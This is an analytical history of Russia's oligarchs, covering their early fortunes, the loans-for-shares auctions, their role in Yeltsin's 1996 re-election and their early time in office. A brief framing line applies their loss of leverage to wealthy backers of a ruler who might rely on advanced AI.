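# Russia's oligarchs, from backing Yeltsin in 1996 to obeying Putin, and what their fall implies for wealthy backers of a ruler who controls advanced AI

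## Who the oligarchs were and how they became rich, 1987–1995

Russia's oligarchs are business owners who grew very rich as the Soviet planned economy gave way to private ownership, and who used part of that wealth to gain influence over the state. The first generation made its money between about 1987 and 1995. In 1996 a small group of these men helped President Boris Yeltsin win re-election, and in 1999 and 2000 some of them helped Vladimir Putin become president.

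For a short time, members of the group openly claimed to be running the country. *Moscow's Group of Seven* (Freeland, Thornhill and Gower, 1996), an article in the Financial Times, described seven businessmen who met every week, had placed two of their own in high office and controlled the two leading television networks. One of the seven, Boris Berezovsky, told the newspaper that their companies controlled about 50 percent of the economy, which was probably a boast. Analysts in The Moscow Times' *Russia, Inc* doubted it, and some of the country's largest companies, including the gas monopoly Gazprom and the oil producer Lukoil, were outside the group.

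About eight years later, *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) looked at what had become of the tycoons of the Yeltsin period. Berezovsky and the media owner Vladimir Gusinsky were in exile. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who had become the richest of them, was in prison. The financial crisis of 1998 had destroyed Alexander Smolensky's banking group. Of the seven, only Vladimir Potanin and the partners Mikhail Fridman and Pyotr Aven kept their main businesses intact.

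### Oligarchs, patrons and leverage

The novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn was the first to apply the word "oligarchy" to the new rich, in a 1994 speech to the Russian parliament, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Men Who Run Russia*. Scholars have since used "oligarch" more or less broadly. Guriev and Rachinsky mean a businessman with enough resources to influence national politics, and list 22 owners or groups of partners as of 2003. Braguinsky's *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia* (2009) includes the whole business elite of the 1990s, even managers of state companies, and traces the careers of 296 people. A definition closer to Guriev and Rachinsky's is the most useful for explaining why these men lost their influence: an oligarch is a very rich business owner whose fortune depends on the state and who has, or once had, influence over it.

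A patron is a wealthy person who gives money, media coverage or other support to someone seeking or holding power. The seven men of 1996 were both oligarchs and patrons, but many Russian oligarchs have never put anyone in office.

Leverage is the ability to change what a ruler does by withholding something he needs or by threatening to remove him. It has three parts:

- **Need.** The ruler must need something that the patron supplies, such as money or favourable television.
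- **Withholding.** The patron must be able to refuse it. He cannot if the ruler is free to take the bank or the television station away from him.
- **Joint action.** Patrons must usually act together, since a ruler can replace one uncooperative banker with that banker's rival.

A patron who lacks any one of these may still have access to the ruler, but only as long as the ruler allows it. The three conditions apply to wealthy backers of any ruler, including one who might some day rely on advanced AI systems where Yeltsin and Putin relied on people.

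### The first fortunes

Between 1987 and 1991 the Soviet government under Mikhail Gorbachev gradually legalised private business through laws that let individuals work for themselves, own business property and set up firms for profit. Gloster (2012), an English judge, described these changes in her ruling on Berezovsky's London lawsuit against his former associate, the oil tycoon Roman Abramovich. Many of the early firms were cooperatives, small businesses owned by their members. Gusinsky, who came to business from the theatre, started several small companies that dealt in goods such as women's jewellery and metal garages before he founded Most-Bank in 1989.

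Much larger sums came from trade at controlled prices. The state still fixed the domestic prices of oil, gas and metals after private traders could sell them abroad. A chapter in the economics volume *When Is Transition Over?* estimates that these raw materials sometimes cost less than 1 percent of the world price in 1991 and 1992, and that total gains from exporting them equaled about 30 percent of Russia's GDP in 1992. Making money this way took no special business skill, only access to the goods and a way to get them out of the country, and officials controlled both. Even in 1996, The Moscow Times reported, Alfa Eco, the oil exporter in Fridman's group, relied entirely on government decrees for access to the state's pipelines and expected to ship 5 million tons of crude that year, worth $600 million.

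Berezovsky's company LogoVAZ did the same inside Russia, buying Lada cars from the state manufacturer AvtoVAZ at very low export prices and reselling them to Russians for far more. According to The New York Review of Books, car dealers in those years had margins of almost 100 percent, and customers paid in cash.

Profits from trade then went into banks, which private enterprises had been free to own since the late 1980s. The state was the best customer a bank could have. The government lacked a proper treasury network, so it kept customs receipts and budget money in accounts at private banks, which could lend the money out or buy dollars with it until the government asked for it back. Prices were rising so fast in the early 1990s that holding the money for a few extra weeks was worth a great deal. Alfa Bank held accounts for the State Customs Committee in the Moscow region and in several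 cities in the Urals. Several quasi-state foreign-trade associations founded Potanin's Uneximbank in 1993. Potanin described it as "a commercial bank with a government mentality", and in less than two years it was one of the ten largest banks in Russia.

The last of the early routes was voucher privatisation. From 1992 the government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and people who already had capital could buy them in bulk. Guriev and Rachinsky give the example of Kakha Bendukidze, who used vouchers he had bought up to take a controlling stake in the engineering works Uralmash for a fraction of its later price. The older, Soviet-era managers whom Russians called "red directors" often needed to buy very little. They had stopped answering to the planners by 1991, and privatisation turned the control they already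 had into ownership.

Of the 296 tycoons in Braguinsky's data, 43 percent came from the nomenklatura, the privileged class of Soviet officials and managers. The rest were outsiders, who were younger, better educated and disproportionately Jewish. Braguinsky connects the high share of Jews with the barriers they had faced under the Soviet system. The outsiders tended to start in parts of the economy that the planners had neglected, so their first success depended less on official connections. But the overwhelming majority of them went on to build special relationships with the government. Braguinsky argues that they needed these relationships because property was only as safe as its owner's political support.

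The oligarchs' fortunes were still modest in 1995. The first credible Russian ranking of that year, which Braguinsky uses, put the 20 richest people at between $40 million and $150 million each. By the spring of 2004, Guriev and Rachinsky valued the holdings of Khodorkovsky and his partners at $24.4 billion. Most of the growth came from one oil company, Yukos, which Khodorkovsky's bank obtained from the state in December 1995 under loans for shares, a scheme in which bankers lent the government money against shares in state companies and then kept the shares. So when these men became Yeltsin's patrons, they had yet to gain most of their wealth, and the state controlled the assets it would come from.

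### The seven bankers in 1995

Russians later called the seven the semibankirshchina, the "rule of the seven bankers", after the seven nobles who briefly governed the country in 1610.

Berezovsky, born in 1946, was a mathematician who had spent years advising the car industry. He ran LogoVAZ, Russia's largest independent car dealer, and its in-house bank, although his direct share in LogoVAZ was only 6.78 percent in 1996. He preferred controlling a company's management, and with it the cash, to owning the company. Gusinsky headed Most-Group, which had interests in nearly 50 enterprises and close ties to Moscow's mayor, Yury Luzhkov. Khodorkovsky, a former official of the Communist youth league and only 32, had built the bank Menatep and used it to buy textile, food and chemical plants, whose combined sales reached $1 billion in 1995.

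Potanin, also in his thirties, had Uneximbank and its links to the old foreign-trade organisations. Fridman's Alfa Group exported oil, produced cement and dealt in art, and Aven, Russia's foreign trade minister in 1992, ran its bank. Smolensky started out in construction. His Stolichny Savings Bank sought deposits from ordinary Muscovites, and its assets nearly doubled over 1994–95, to about $800 million.

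Several of them were minor figures in terms of bank assets. The Moscow Times ranked Stolichny 16th among Russian banks in 1996, Most-Bank 18th and Alfa Bank 19th. Freeland and colleagues describe the men as savage rivals until 1996, so they had no means of jointly using whatever influence each man had over the government in 1995.

### A strong presidency and a weak state

On paper, Yeltsin had more than enough power to deal with the oligarchs. In October 1993 he used force to defeat a hostile parliament, and that December he put a new constitution to a referendum. *The Constitution of the Russian Federation* gives the official turnout as 54.8 percent, with 58.4 percent of those voting in favour. The new constitution lets the president appoint the prime minister with the consent of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, dismiss the whole government, and in certain cases dissolve the Duma.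 The president can also issue decrees, the power that interested businessmen most, because a single decree could create a television company or exempt a factory from its taxes.

The state below the president worked badly. The treasury could not collect enough tax to pay its own employees, and Freeland and colleagues wrote in 1996 of mounting wage arrears and collapsing government finances. Many regional governments had borrowed heavily from banks owned by the seven and their competitors. The historian Robert Service, an expert witness for Abramovich in the London case, called the courts of the period "notoriously venal". His report was partisan, but the other side's historian agreed that the legal system was defective. The oil company Sibneft also warned foreign investors in 1997 that they might find it difficult or impossible to get redress in a Russian court.

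Businessmen therefore paid for protection, which they called krysha, Russian for "roof". Gloster distinguishes two kinds. Criminal gangs commonly supplied physical krysha, which kept other gangs away, and they often collected debts and settled disputes as well. Private security firms also did much of this work, and large companies hired their own guards; Smolensky's group had its own armoured-car company. Political krysha meant a well-connected man who obtained favours from the government and kept hostile officials away. Abramovich told the court that nobody could hold on to a company like his without both.

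In 1993 a gun battle between gangs outside Berezovsky's main showroom killed three men, and in June 1994 a remote-controlled bomb killed his driver and badly burned him. He told the court that these attacks drove him into politics, though he also said that politics had been his main interest since about 1992. Either way, he concluded that if his wealth needed political protection, it was safer to provide it himself.

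Yeltsin had the formal authority to ruin any of the bankers, and the 1993 constitution would have allowed much of what Putin later did to the oligarchs. But Yeltsin lacked the money, the reliable police and courts, and perhaps the wish to use it. He also faced an election in 1996, for which he would need television.

### Two television channels

Ostankino was the state broadcaster and the only network that reached nearly the whole country. In the course of 1994 Berezovsky persuaded Yeltsin to sell part of it. His argument, as Gloster records it, was frankly political: the channel could support the president's re-election. Yeltsin agreed on condition that the state keep a majority. A decree of 29 November 1994 created a new company, ORT, to take over the channel, with 51 percent for the state and 49 percent for private investors whom Berezovsky would bring together. (The Moscow Times wrote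 in 1996 that the investors had received the 51 percent. Gloster's account, which rests on the evidence of a long trial, is the safer one.)

The private investors held only a minority stake in ORT, but they gained effective control over what it broadcast by agreeing to pay for its programmes. The state could do little without them, because ORT's charter required two thirds of the shares to be present at a shareholders' meeting and did not let a simple majority appoint the board. LogoVAZ took only 8 percent, but Berezovsky persuaded other tycoons to buy most of the rest of the private stake. The station went on air in April 1995, and that September and October they signed powers of attorney that let him vote their shares. He later bought them out, as they were tired of the running costs.

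Gloster found that control of ORT was the main source of Berezovsky's political influence from 1995 to 2000. That control was fragile because the state still owned most of the company, and his position depended on a presidential decree, a charter and the state's goodwill.

Gusinsky's channel, NTV, looked far more independent. As censorship in Yeltsin's favour grew at Ostankino, leading journalists there, including Yevgeny Kiselyov, presenter of the weekly news programme Itogi, decided they could no longer work there. In 1993 they founded NTV with Gusinsky, whose bank financed it. It was Russia's first privately owned national broadcaster, and Gusinsky added the daily newspaper Segodnya and the radio station Ekho Moskvy to it. But NTV also depended on the government, because the state controlled the frequencies. At first it broadcast only in the evenings, on a channel shared with a state educational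 service, as Times Higher Education's *Yeltsin stops OU station broadcast* (1996) describes.

Gusinsky's independence soon brought him into conflict with the Kremlin. When Russian troops entered the breakaway republic of Chechnya at the end of 1994, NTV's reporting angered Alexander Korzhakov, the head of Yeltsin's security service. Kremlin guards raided the Moscow office of Most-Bank, and Gusinsky, unsure of his safety, fled to London. He returned, brought NTV closer to the Kremlin's line, and in 1996 sold a large minority stake in it to Gazprom.

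## Loans for shares and Yeltsin's re-election, 1995–1996

By the autumn of 1995 Yeltsin's allies controlled a television channel, but his government had almost no money. The year's budget included an expected $1.9 billion or so from selling state companies, of which only about $36 million had been raised by September. The Duma had forbidden the government to privatise its oil shares, and other sales had nearly stopped. Potanin proposed getting round the ban by having private bankers lend the government money and hold shares in large state companies as security, which would not formally be a sale.

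Anatoly Chubais, the first deputy prime minister who ran privatisation, accepted the idea. The political scientist Daniel Treisman (2010) reviewed the records in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* and found several motives. The government needed cash to keep inflation down. Chubais wanted to replace Soviet-era managers who were running up debts and leaving workers unpaid, and he expected this to become harder once the Communists gained seats in the December 1995 parliamentary election. Yeltsin also wanted the new businessmen on his side for the presidential election due in June 1996.

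### How the scheme worked

The government started with a list of 43 companies. Managers lobbied to have most of them taken off, which left 16, and four of those attracted no bids. The remaining 12 included the oil companies Yukos, Sibneft, Sidanko, Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz and the nickel producer Norilsk Nickel.

In November and December 1995 the government auctioned the right to lend it money. The winner of each auction paid the loan into the federal budget and received a block of shares, usually a minority stake, to manage in trust. The twelve loans came to about $800 million. The government had until September 1996 to repay the loans and recover its shares. If it did not, the lender could sell the shares at a second auction and keep 30 percent of any profit. The government never repaid, and the lenders sold the shares, usually to themselves.

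The insiders who ran the auctions made sure there was little competition. The first auction, for 40 percent of Surgutneftegaz, took place on 3 November 1995 in the Siberian town of Surgut. Two bidders reached the auction room. The organisers had turned away a third because of its paperwork, and the local airport closed that day. The company's own pension fund won. In other auctions the winners were often front companies for the auctioneers, and they bid just above the starting price. More than once a disqualified investor tore open his envelope to show that he had offered tens or hundreds of millions of dollars more than the winner, though some of these rivals may not have had the cash.

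### A loan that depended on an election

The lenders had handed over their money by the end of 1995 but could not own the shares until after September 1996, and the presidential election fell between those dates. Most people expected Yeltsin's main rival, the Communist leader Gennady Zyuganov, to win and cancel the deals, probably without compensation. If he won, a banker who had lent the government $159 million could lose both the money and the shares. Buyers in an ordinary sale in 1995 would also have been at risk from a Communist victory, but they would have had legal title to defend. The lenders had only a claim on a government that might be out of office by August.

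Foreign investors thought the risk too high. Berezovsky looked for partners for Sibneft at Mercedes, Daewoo and among New York investment bankers, but found none. The financier George Soros reportedly told Berezovsky's associate Alex Goldfarb that the Communists would win and that the shares were "worth nothing". Soros later recalled warning Berezovsky that he "would hang from a lamppost" if Zyuganov were elected.

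The delay also left the lenders dependent on Yeltsin's government, which could still repay the loans. In April 1996 the head of the privatisation agency and the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, publicly discussed whether to repay them. The tycoons responded by publishing an appeal to all sides to cooperate and by meeting Zyuganov to discuss it. Treisman is unsure whether they meant to frighten the Kremlin. If they did, this was the closest they came to using leverage during the campaign. The threat would have been weak, because a Communist president would have hurt them more than Chernomyrdin could.

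Accounts differ on how much the scheme added to the tycoons' loyalty. Yegor Gaidar, Yeltsin's former prime minister, disliked the way the auctions were run but thought Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without them. Treisman doubts that the tycoons needed the incentive, because they had ample other reason to fear the Communists. Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions but still used NTV to support Yeltsin. Fridman and Aven complained angrily about being left out but also joined the re-election effort. On this evidence, loans for shares gave three of the seven bankers (Potanin, Khodorkovsky and Berezovsky) more to lose if Yeltsin was defeated, but it does not explain why all seven backed him.

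After Yeltsin's victory in July, the government had two months to find $800 million, take back the shares and resell them for more. Treisman is not certain why it did not try. No concrete allegation of a bribe has surfaced, even though Gusinsky, who had no part in the scheme, later used his newspapers and television to attack the officials responsible. Treisman guesses that Yeltsin was too ill, and his aides too busy keeping him alive, to fight the lenders for the companies.

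### The price of Yukos

Yukos is the best-known case. Khodorkovsky's bank Menatep lent the state $159 million and received 45 percent of the company as security. In October 1995 the Moscow stock market valued Yukos at about $646 million, so the stake was worth about $290 million.

When Menatep sold the stake, in effect to itself, the state was entitled to 70 percent of whatever the shares fetched above the loan. Its total receipts from the loan and the sale were $159.8 million, so the sale itself brought in only about $0.8 million. The sale price must have been about $160.1 million, barely a million dollars more than Menatep had already lent. Compared with the market value, the discount was:

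($290.5 million − $159.8 million) ÷ $290.5 million = 45 percent

By August and September 1996 the stake was worth about $298 million. If the government had borrowed the money elsewhere, repaid Menatep and sold the shares at that price, it would have kept about $139 million after clearing the debt.

The stock market is only a rough guide, however. All of Russia's listed companies were worth only about $19 billion in total, and the quoted price was for small parcels of shares, whereas 45 percent of Yukos was close to a controlling stake. A block that size would normally sell for more per share, which suggests the true discount was larger. But the buyer also took on a company in terrible condition. Khodorkovsky put its debts at $3 billion, and its main production unit was selling its oil through a network of Chechen gangsters.

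Later valuations of Yukos can support very different conclusions about the price Khodorkovsky paid. At the end of 1999, after the financial crisis, the company was worth $235 million, and at that price his 45 percent would have been worth less than he had paid for it. At the end of 2003, a few weeks after his arrest, the company was worth $32.8 billion.

### Treisman's re-examination

By 2010 most writers regarded loans for shares as the great crime of the Yeltsin years. Chrystia Freeland, one of the journalists who interviewed the seven bankers in 1996, called it a "Faustian bargain" in a later book. The economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote that the new owners had enriched themselves and left the companies close to bankruptcy. Treisman checked these judgments against company accounts and share prices. These are his estimates for five of the stakes:

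| Company | Winner | Stake pledged | Loan ($m) | Total received by the state ($m) | Market value, October 1995 ($m) | Discount, 1995 prices | Discount, 1996 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | Khodorkovsky | 45% | 159 | 159.8 | 290.5 | 45% | 46% |
| Sibneft | Berezovsky and Abramovich | 51% | 100.1 | 107.3 | 128.1 | 16% | 53% |
| Norilsk Nickel | Potanin | 38% | 170.1 | 230.2 | 263.6 | 13% | 28% |
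| Lukoil | Its managers | 5% | 35.0 | 41.0 | 383.0 | 89% | 88% |
| Surgutneftegaz | Its managers | 40% | 88.3 | 88.3 | 288.3 | 69% | 89% |

At 1995 prices, the three oligarch groups gained about $185 million in total, while the "red directors" who already ran Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz gained about $542 million. Treisman concludes that the old Soviet managers were the biggest winners. His discount for Surgutneftegaz is too high because it leaves out $227 million of the company's overdue taxes, which the winner had to pay within ten days. With the taxes included, the buyer paid more than the 1995 market value, although it recovered part of that money as the main shareholder of a company with fewer debts. His conclusion still holds because the Lukoil discount, about $342 million, is larger than the three oligarch groups' discounts combined.

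Treisman also argues that the scheme was smaller than its reputation suggests. The pledged shares were together worth $1.5–1.9 billion, or 8–10 percent of the stock market. The government had given away more than that in Gazprom alone, whose managers and workers received at least $1 billion worth of shares in exchange for vouchers.

He also finds the oligarchs' discounts fairly normal. In a study of 630 share sales by governments around the world, the average discount was 34 percent. This comparison is less convincing. A government that sells shares cheaply on an open market does so to attract many buyers, and anyone can apply. The Russian auctioneers kept buyers out, including some who had offered more. The state's relevant loss is the difference between the winning bid and the highest bid the organisers refused, and nobody can now establish how many of the refused bids were genuine.

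His strongest evidence is what happened to the companies afterwards. Between 1999 and 2003, output rose by 62 percent at the oil companies sold to oligarchs, by 46 percent at those sold to their own managers, and by 15 percent at three that the state still owned. Reported profits grew even faster, 36-fold at Yukos between 1996 and 2001, but that figure is less reliable. Oil companies in the 1990s often moved their profits into separate trading firms, so part of the rise may only mean that the owners had stopped hiding the money. Output is harder to hide, and its growth contradicts Stiglitz's picture of ruined companies.

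Treisman concedes to the critics that the auctions looked blatantly corrupt, and that for about three years afterwards the new owners did all they could to squeeze out minority shareholders, sometimes illegally. He adds that they defaulted on loans from Western banks after the 1998 crisis, and he calls the scheme a public relations disaster that later helped Putin's government look clean by comparison. This last point mattered most for the tycoons, because even if they ran their companies well, few Russians believed that they owned them honestly, and a later president could count on that distrust.

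### The Davos agreement and Chubais's team

In January 1996 Yeltsin's approval rating was 6 percent, according to the Belfer Center's *Assessing Russia's Democratic Presidential Election* (1996), a review by Harvard researchers who had followed the campaign for two years. The Communists had just come first in the parliamentary election. When their leader, Zyuganov, appeared at the World Economic Forum in Davos that winter, Western politicians and journalists received him as the probable next president.

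Several of the Russian tycoons were also at Davos, where they agreed to stop him. Freeland and colleagues reported that November that the tycoons chose Chubais to revive Yeltsin's campaign. Yeltsin had recently dismissed Chubais from the government after the Communists' success. The businessmen put together a campaign team under Chubais that included Yeltsin's daughter, Tatyana Dyachenko.

But Yeltsin already had a campaign chief, Oleg Soskovets, a deputy prime minister from the metals industry. Soskovets was running a nationalist campaign with the help of Korzhakov, Yeltsin's security chief. In March Chubais and the bankers showed Yeltsin polls in which he was losing. Korzhakov wanted him to cancel or postpone the election. Instead Yeltsin removed Soskovets, and Chubais took over the campaign.

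The choice between holding and cancelling the election mattered more to the tycoons than any single donation. To win an election, Yeltsin needed television, advertising and money, which the bankers could provide, whereas to cancel it he would have needed soldiers and security officers, whom Korzhakov and his allies could supply.

### Television

According to the Belfer Center, the European Institute for the Media found that Yeltsin received 53 percent of all media coverage of the campaign and Zyuganov 18 percent. The institute also scored each candidate, adding a point for every positive story and subtracting one for every negative story. Yeltsin scored +492 and Zyuganov −313 before the first round on 16 June. Before the second round on 3 July, Yeltsin scored +247 and Zyuganov −240. The institute thought the coverage was less fair than in 1991, when one of the two national channels had openly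 criticised Yeltsin.

All three national channels supported Yeltsin, but the tycoons influenced only two of them, Berezovsky's ORT and Gusinsky's NTV. NTV's president, Igor Malashenko, joined the campaign team and discussed with its members which story should lead the news. The third channel, RTR, belonged to the state, and in February Yeltsin replaced its independent-minded director with a more obedient one.

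Yeltsin's government and its allies also pressured the press directly. Officials told newspaper owners that their licences and office leases were "under review". The campaign paid journalists for favourable stories, and one journalist told the Harvard researchers that the rate was $1,000 for a television report. Many others supported Yeltsin without payment because they believed that a Communist government would end press freedom.

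NeMoskva's *30 Years of the "Vote or Lose" Campaign* (2026), a Russian news site's retrospective, describes the advertising for Yeltsin, which included a national tour of rock and pop stars aimed at young voters and a free newspaper called "God Forbid!", printed in millions of copies, that portrayed life after a Communist victory as hunger, repression and civil war. American consultants also worked for the campaign in secret, and Kramer's *Rescuing Boris* (1996), a Time cover story, gave them much of the credit for Yeltsin's victory. The Harvard researchers thought the consultants were promoting themselves and that the Russian team had run the campaign.

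Zyuganov's campaign helped his opponents. According to the left-wing weekly Green Left's *Russian elections*, his strategists decided early not to buy television advertisements, although broadcasting was the only regular source of news for much of the population.

### How much the campaign cost, and who paid

Berezovsky told the Financial Times that the businessmen had contributed about $3 million. A candidate could legally spend only $2.9 million, so his figure is suspiciously close to the most he could have admitted to. It is also far too low. Yeltsin's television advertisements cost $15,000 to $30,000 a minute, so the entire legal budget would have bought about 100 to 190 minutes and nothing else.

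Private estimates collected by the Belfer Center ran well into the hundreds of millions of dollars. *Yeltsin's Stunning Victory*, a 1996 American analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, gave a preliminary figure of 2.5 trillion rubles, or about $500 million at the exchange rate of the time. No published accounts settle the matter, and the estimates may not all cover the same things.

The source of the money is just as uncertain. David Hoffman, a Washington Post journalist who wrote a history of the oligarchs, argues that they made a net profit from the campaign because the government gave them special deals on cheap state bonds. If he is right, the state paid for much of the campaign through the bankers' accounts, and the bankers kept a share. They would have provided Yeltsin a valuable service by hiding the use of state funds, but they would not have been independent donors. Other banks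 could then have done the same job if the government had offered them the same bonds.

### The photocopier box

Between the two rounds of voting, Korzhakov's security officers stopped two members of the campaign team, Sergei Lisovsky and Arkady Yevstafyev, as they left the government's headquarters carrying a photocopier box with $538,000 in cash. The money equaled almost a fifth of the legal spending limit for Yeltsin's whole campaign.

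Korzhakov had caught his rivals breaking the law, but within days Yeltsin dismissed him and Soskovets. Berezovsky later told the Financial Times that the businessmen had wanted "to cut the right wing and the left wing", and presented the dismissals as their work. Grigory Yavlinsky, the liberal candidate who had come fourth, had also made the removal of Korzhakov, Soskovets and several others a condition of his support, and Yeltsin needed his voters. The outcome suited the bankers very well, because no armed service close to the president now had a leader hostile to them, and Chubais became Yeltsin's chief of staff soon after the election.

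### Did the tycoons decide the election?

Yeltsin won the first round with 35.3 percent of the vote to Zyuganov's 32.0, and the second with 54.4 percent to 40.7, a lead of about 10 million votes. (Some accounts give 53.8 and 40.3 for the second round, which count spoiled ballots in the total.) Berezovsky claimed much of the credit, and said that without private media "we would not win elections". There are four other explanations for the victory.

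One explanation for Yeltsin's victory is that he bought votes with public money. Treisman argued this in Foreign Affairs shortly after the election, and Phillips (1999) summarises and disputes his article in *Leaving the Past Behind*. Yeltsin doubled the minimum pension from 1 May and ordered compensation for people who had lost their savings to inflation. In a poll, 38 percent of his voters said that his effort to pay overdue wages had influenced them, more than for any other issue. The sums were far larger than anything the bankers claimed to have given. Faster pension payments alone would cost $2.4 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin's Payment Vow May Fuel Inflation*, and the government forced the central bank to hand over an extra $1 billion for campaign promises. While travelling, Yeltsin gave cars to miners and trucks to farmers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin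 Banks Too Heavily on His Election Promises*, until his economics minister warned that the budget could not cover any more.

Phillips objects that Zyuganov had promised the same things, and that Yeltsin often failed to pay. Yeltsin admitted this at a rally on 1 May, and just before the second round a campaign worker for another candidate complained that local pensioners were still waiting for their money from January. *Did Yeltsin buy elections?*, a later statistical study, partly supports both men. It finds that unpaid wages fell around elections between 1993 and 1999, but finds only weak evidence that pensions and federal spending rose.

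Richter (2006), in *Wage arrears and economic voting in Russia*, used a household survey to estimate how many votes unpaid wages lost Yeltsin. About half of all workers were owed money. Among them, support for him in the second round fell from around 65 percent to 49 percent, which reduced his total vote by about 4 percent, or roughly 1.6 million votes. Even if all of those people had voted for Zyuganov instead, the swing would have been about 3 million votes, less than a third of Yeltsin's lead. Yeltsin would probably have won the run-off without paying any overdue wages, and paying them late would not have lost him many more votes.

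Fear of the Communists explains more of the second round. The Belfer Center estimated that 80 percent of Russians were worse off than before Yeltsin took office, and concluded that people had voted against Zyuganov rather than for Yeltsin. The fear had some basis, since Zyuganov spoke admiringly of Stalin and his party's platform defended forced collectivisation. A Carnegie Endowment (2016) commentary guesses that he would have become, at best, a second Alexander Lukashenko, the authoritarian ruler of Belarus. The analysts Angela Stent and Lilia Shevtsova, whom Phillips quotes, thought at the time that new business interests were already too strong for anyone to restore the Soviet economy, but voters could prefer Yeltsin without expecting a full return to the past.

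Election results also suggest that a majority against Zyuganov existed before the television campaign started. In *Elections in Russia, 1991–2008*, Treisman (2009) calculates that the Communists, their allies and Vladimir Zhirinovsky's extreme nationalist party together won 44 percent of the vote, or 30 million votes, in the parliamentary election of December 1995. Zyuganov received 30.1 million votes in the run-off seven months later, though not all from the same people, and almost everyone else who voted chose Yeltsin.

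So the tycoons' help probably mattered most before the first round. In January Yeltsin was far from the natural candidate of the anti-Communist majority, and someone else could have taken that place. In the spring three candidates, the retired general Alexander Lebed, Yavlinsky and the eye surgeon Svyatoslav Fyodorov, discussed forming a joint "third force". The European monitors found that television ignored all of Yeltsin's opponents except Zyuganov and, towards the end, Lebed. The channels helped to reduce the election to a choice between Yeltsin and the Communists, which Yeltsin could win. This is an inference from the pattern of coverage, but it fits the vote better than the idea that the channels won over Communist voters.

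Lebed was the remaining threat. After he met Yeltsin on 9 June, television suddenly began to show him often and favourably, and Yeltsin's team gave him money and advice in return for his support in the second round. He finished third with 14.5 percent. Yeltsin immediately made him secretary of the Security Council, then dismissed him in October. The Harvard researchers call the deal the campaign's most important strategic move. Berezovsky told the Financial Times that the businessmen had arranged the deal, and they did contribute airtime, but only Yeltsin could give Lebed the post that secured his support.

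Fraud added to Yeltsin's vote in some regions, but it would have had to extend far beyond the places where anyone has found it to account for his lead of 10 million votes. In Chechnya, officials counted a million votes and reported exactly 70 percent for Yeltsin, although observers believed that fewer than 500,000 adults lived there. In Tatarstan, officials moved other candidates' first-round votes into his column. In some districts of the ethnic republics, thousands of voters apparently switched from Zyuganov to Yeltsin between the rounds. But Treisman's figures show no sign of the nationwide pattern that appeared after 2000, when the Kremlin's candidates did best wherever turnout was unusually high. In both rounds of 1996, high-turnout regions still leaned slightly towards Zyuganov.

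Television also helped Yeltsin hide a heart attack, and that help came close to deciding the election. He had the heart attack about a week before the run-off and disappeared from view. The campaign said he had a cold, and the Kremlin released a film of him that had been edited because he could not finish a sentence. The Russian media hardly discussed his health. An honest report on any of the three channels might have cost him many votes, though voters would then have had to choose between a gravely ill president and a Communist.

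On balance, the tycoons were one of several causes of Yeltsin's victory. Their support was probably necessary only if the alternative was another anti-Communist candidate or a cancelled election, and they certainly did less than they claimed in November. Their main contribution was television, and they controlled the largest channel with the state's permission.

### "Half the economy"

Treisman tested Berezovsky's boast about the seven men's share of the economy by adding up the 1996 revenues of their main industrial companies, including Yukos, Sibneft, Sidanko, Norilsk Nickel, the car maker AvtoVAZ and the airline Aeroflot. He counted each company in full, as though the bankers already had complete control of it. The total was about 6 percent of GDP. Even that overstates their share, because revenue includes the cost of what a company buys, while GDP counts only the value it adds.

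He lacked figures for banks, television companies and shipping firms, but they might bring the total to 10 percent. Adding the trading firms through which oil companies moved their profits could conceivably raise it to 15 percent, but not to 50. The state electricity company had higher revenues than all twelve companies in the loans-for-shares scheme combined.

People repeated the figure because it was useful. It helped the tycoons attract investment partners and win deference from minor officials. The Communists could cite it as proof that a small clique ran the president, and reformers in the government could blame their own failures on the oligarchs. The red directors attracted less attention but had more effect on economic policy. Their lobbying had preserved controls on domestic oil and gas prices for years, and Soskovets had obtained tax exemptions for the metals industry worth about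 2 percent of GDP. Still, the boast did not sound absurd when the interview appeared, because Potanin was by then a first deputy prime minister and Berezovsky had just joined the Security Council.

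## The bankers in office and the choice of Putin, 1996–2000

Potanin became first deputy prime minister, in charge of the economy, on 14 August 1996 and held the post for seven months. Berezovsky worked at the Security Council, which advises the president on defence and security, for a year from the end of October. His main task was Chechnya, where a ceasefire had just ended the first war. In December 1996 he negotiated the release of more than 20 Russian policemen whom a Chechen commander had taken hostage, and he helped to prepare the peace treaty of May 1997. He mixed this work with business. He hoped to use an oil pipeline that ran through Chechnya, from Azerbaijan to the Black Sea, to gain control of Gazprom. In May 1997 companies linked to him won an auction for a stake in Sibneft.

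Berezovsky's access to Yeltsin's household mattered more to him than his government post. Yeltsin had heart surgery in November 1996 and returned to hospital with pneumonia in January. According to *The Kremlin's Noose*, a history of Berezovsky's feud with Putin, Yeltsin still made the major decisions but relied more and more on his daughter Dyachenko and on Valentin Yumashev, the ghostwriter of his memoirs, who became his chief of staff in March 1997. Berezovsky seldom asked Yeltsin for anything directly and instead sat for hours in Dyachenko's or Yumashev's office.

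That March, Yeltsin sent his daughter to persuade Boris Nemtsov, the 38-year-old governor of Nizhny Novgorod, to join the government as a first deputy prime minister. She drove for seven hours, but Berezovsky heard of the plan, flew there first and told Nemtsov that he, Berezovsky, had decided to appoint him. The story comes from Nemtsov, who disliked him, but it is a reason for caution about Berezovsky's later claim to have made Putin president, because he often knew of decisions early and took credit for them.

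Nemtsov soon showed that ministers could refuse Berezovsky, who wanted to become chairman of Gazprom. In June 1997 Soros promised Berezovsky $1 billion for the plan, and the prime minister, Chernomyrdin, agreed to it. Nemtsov talked Soros out of the plan and told Berezovsky that it would happen "only over my dead body". By Nemtsov's account, Berezovsky replied that he would use ORT to destroy him.

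### The Svyazinvest auction

Svyazinvest was a state holding company with stakes in more than 85 regional telephone operators and 38 percent of Rostelekom, the long-distance carrier. In July 1997 the government put 25 percent plus one share up for auction. Gusinsky had been preparing for the sale for a year. The privatisation minister, Alfred Kokh, had given him permission to find investors and to talk to the security and defence officials who used the company's lines. His partners were Fridman's Alfa Bank, the Spanish operator Telefonica and the investment bank Credit Suisse First Boston. Potanin's Uneximbank bid with Soros, Deutsche Morgan Grenfell and Morgan Stanley Asset Management.

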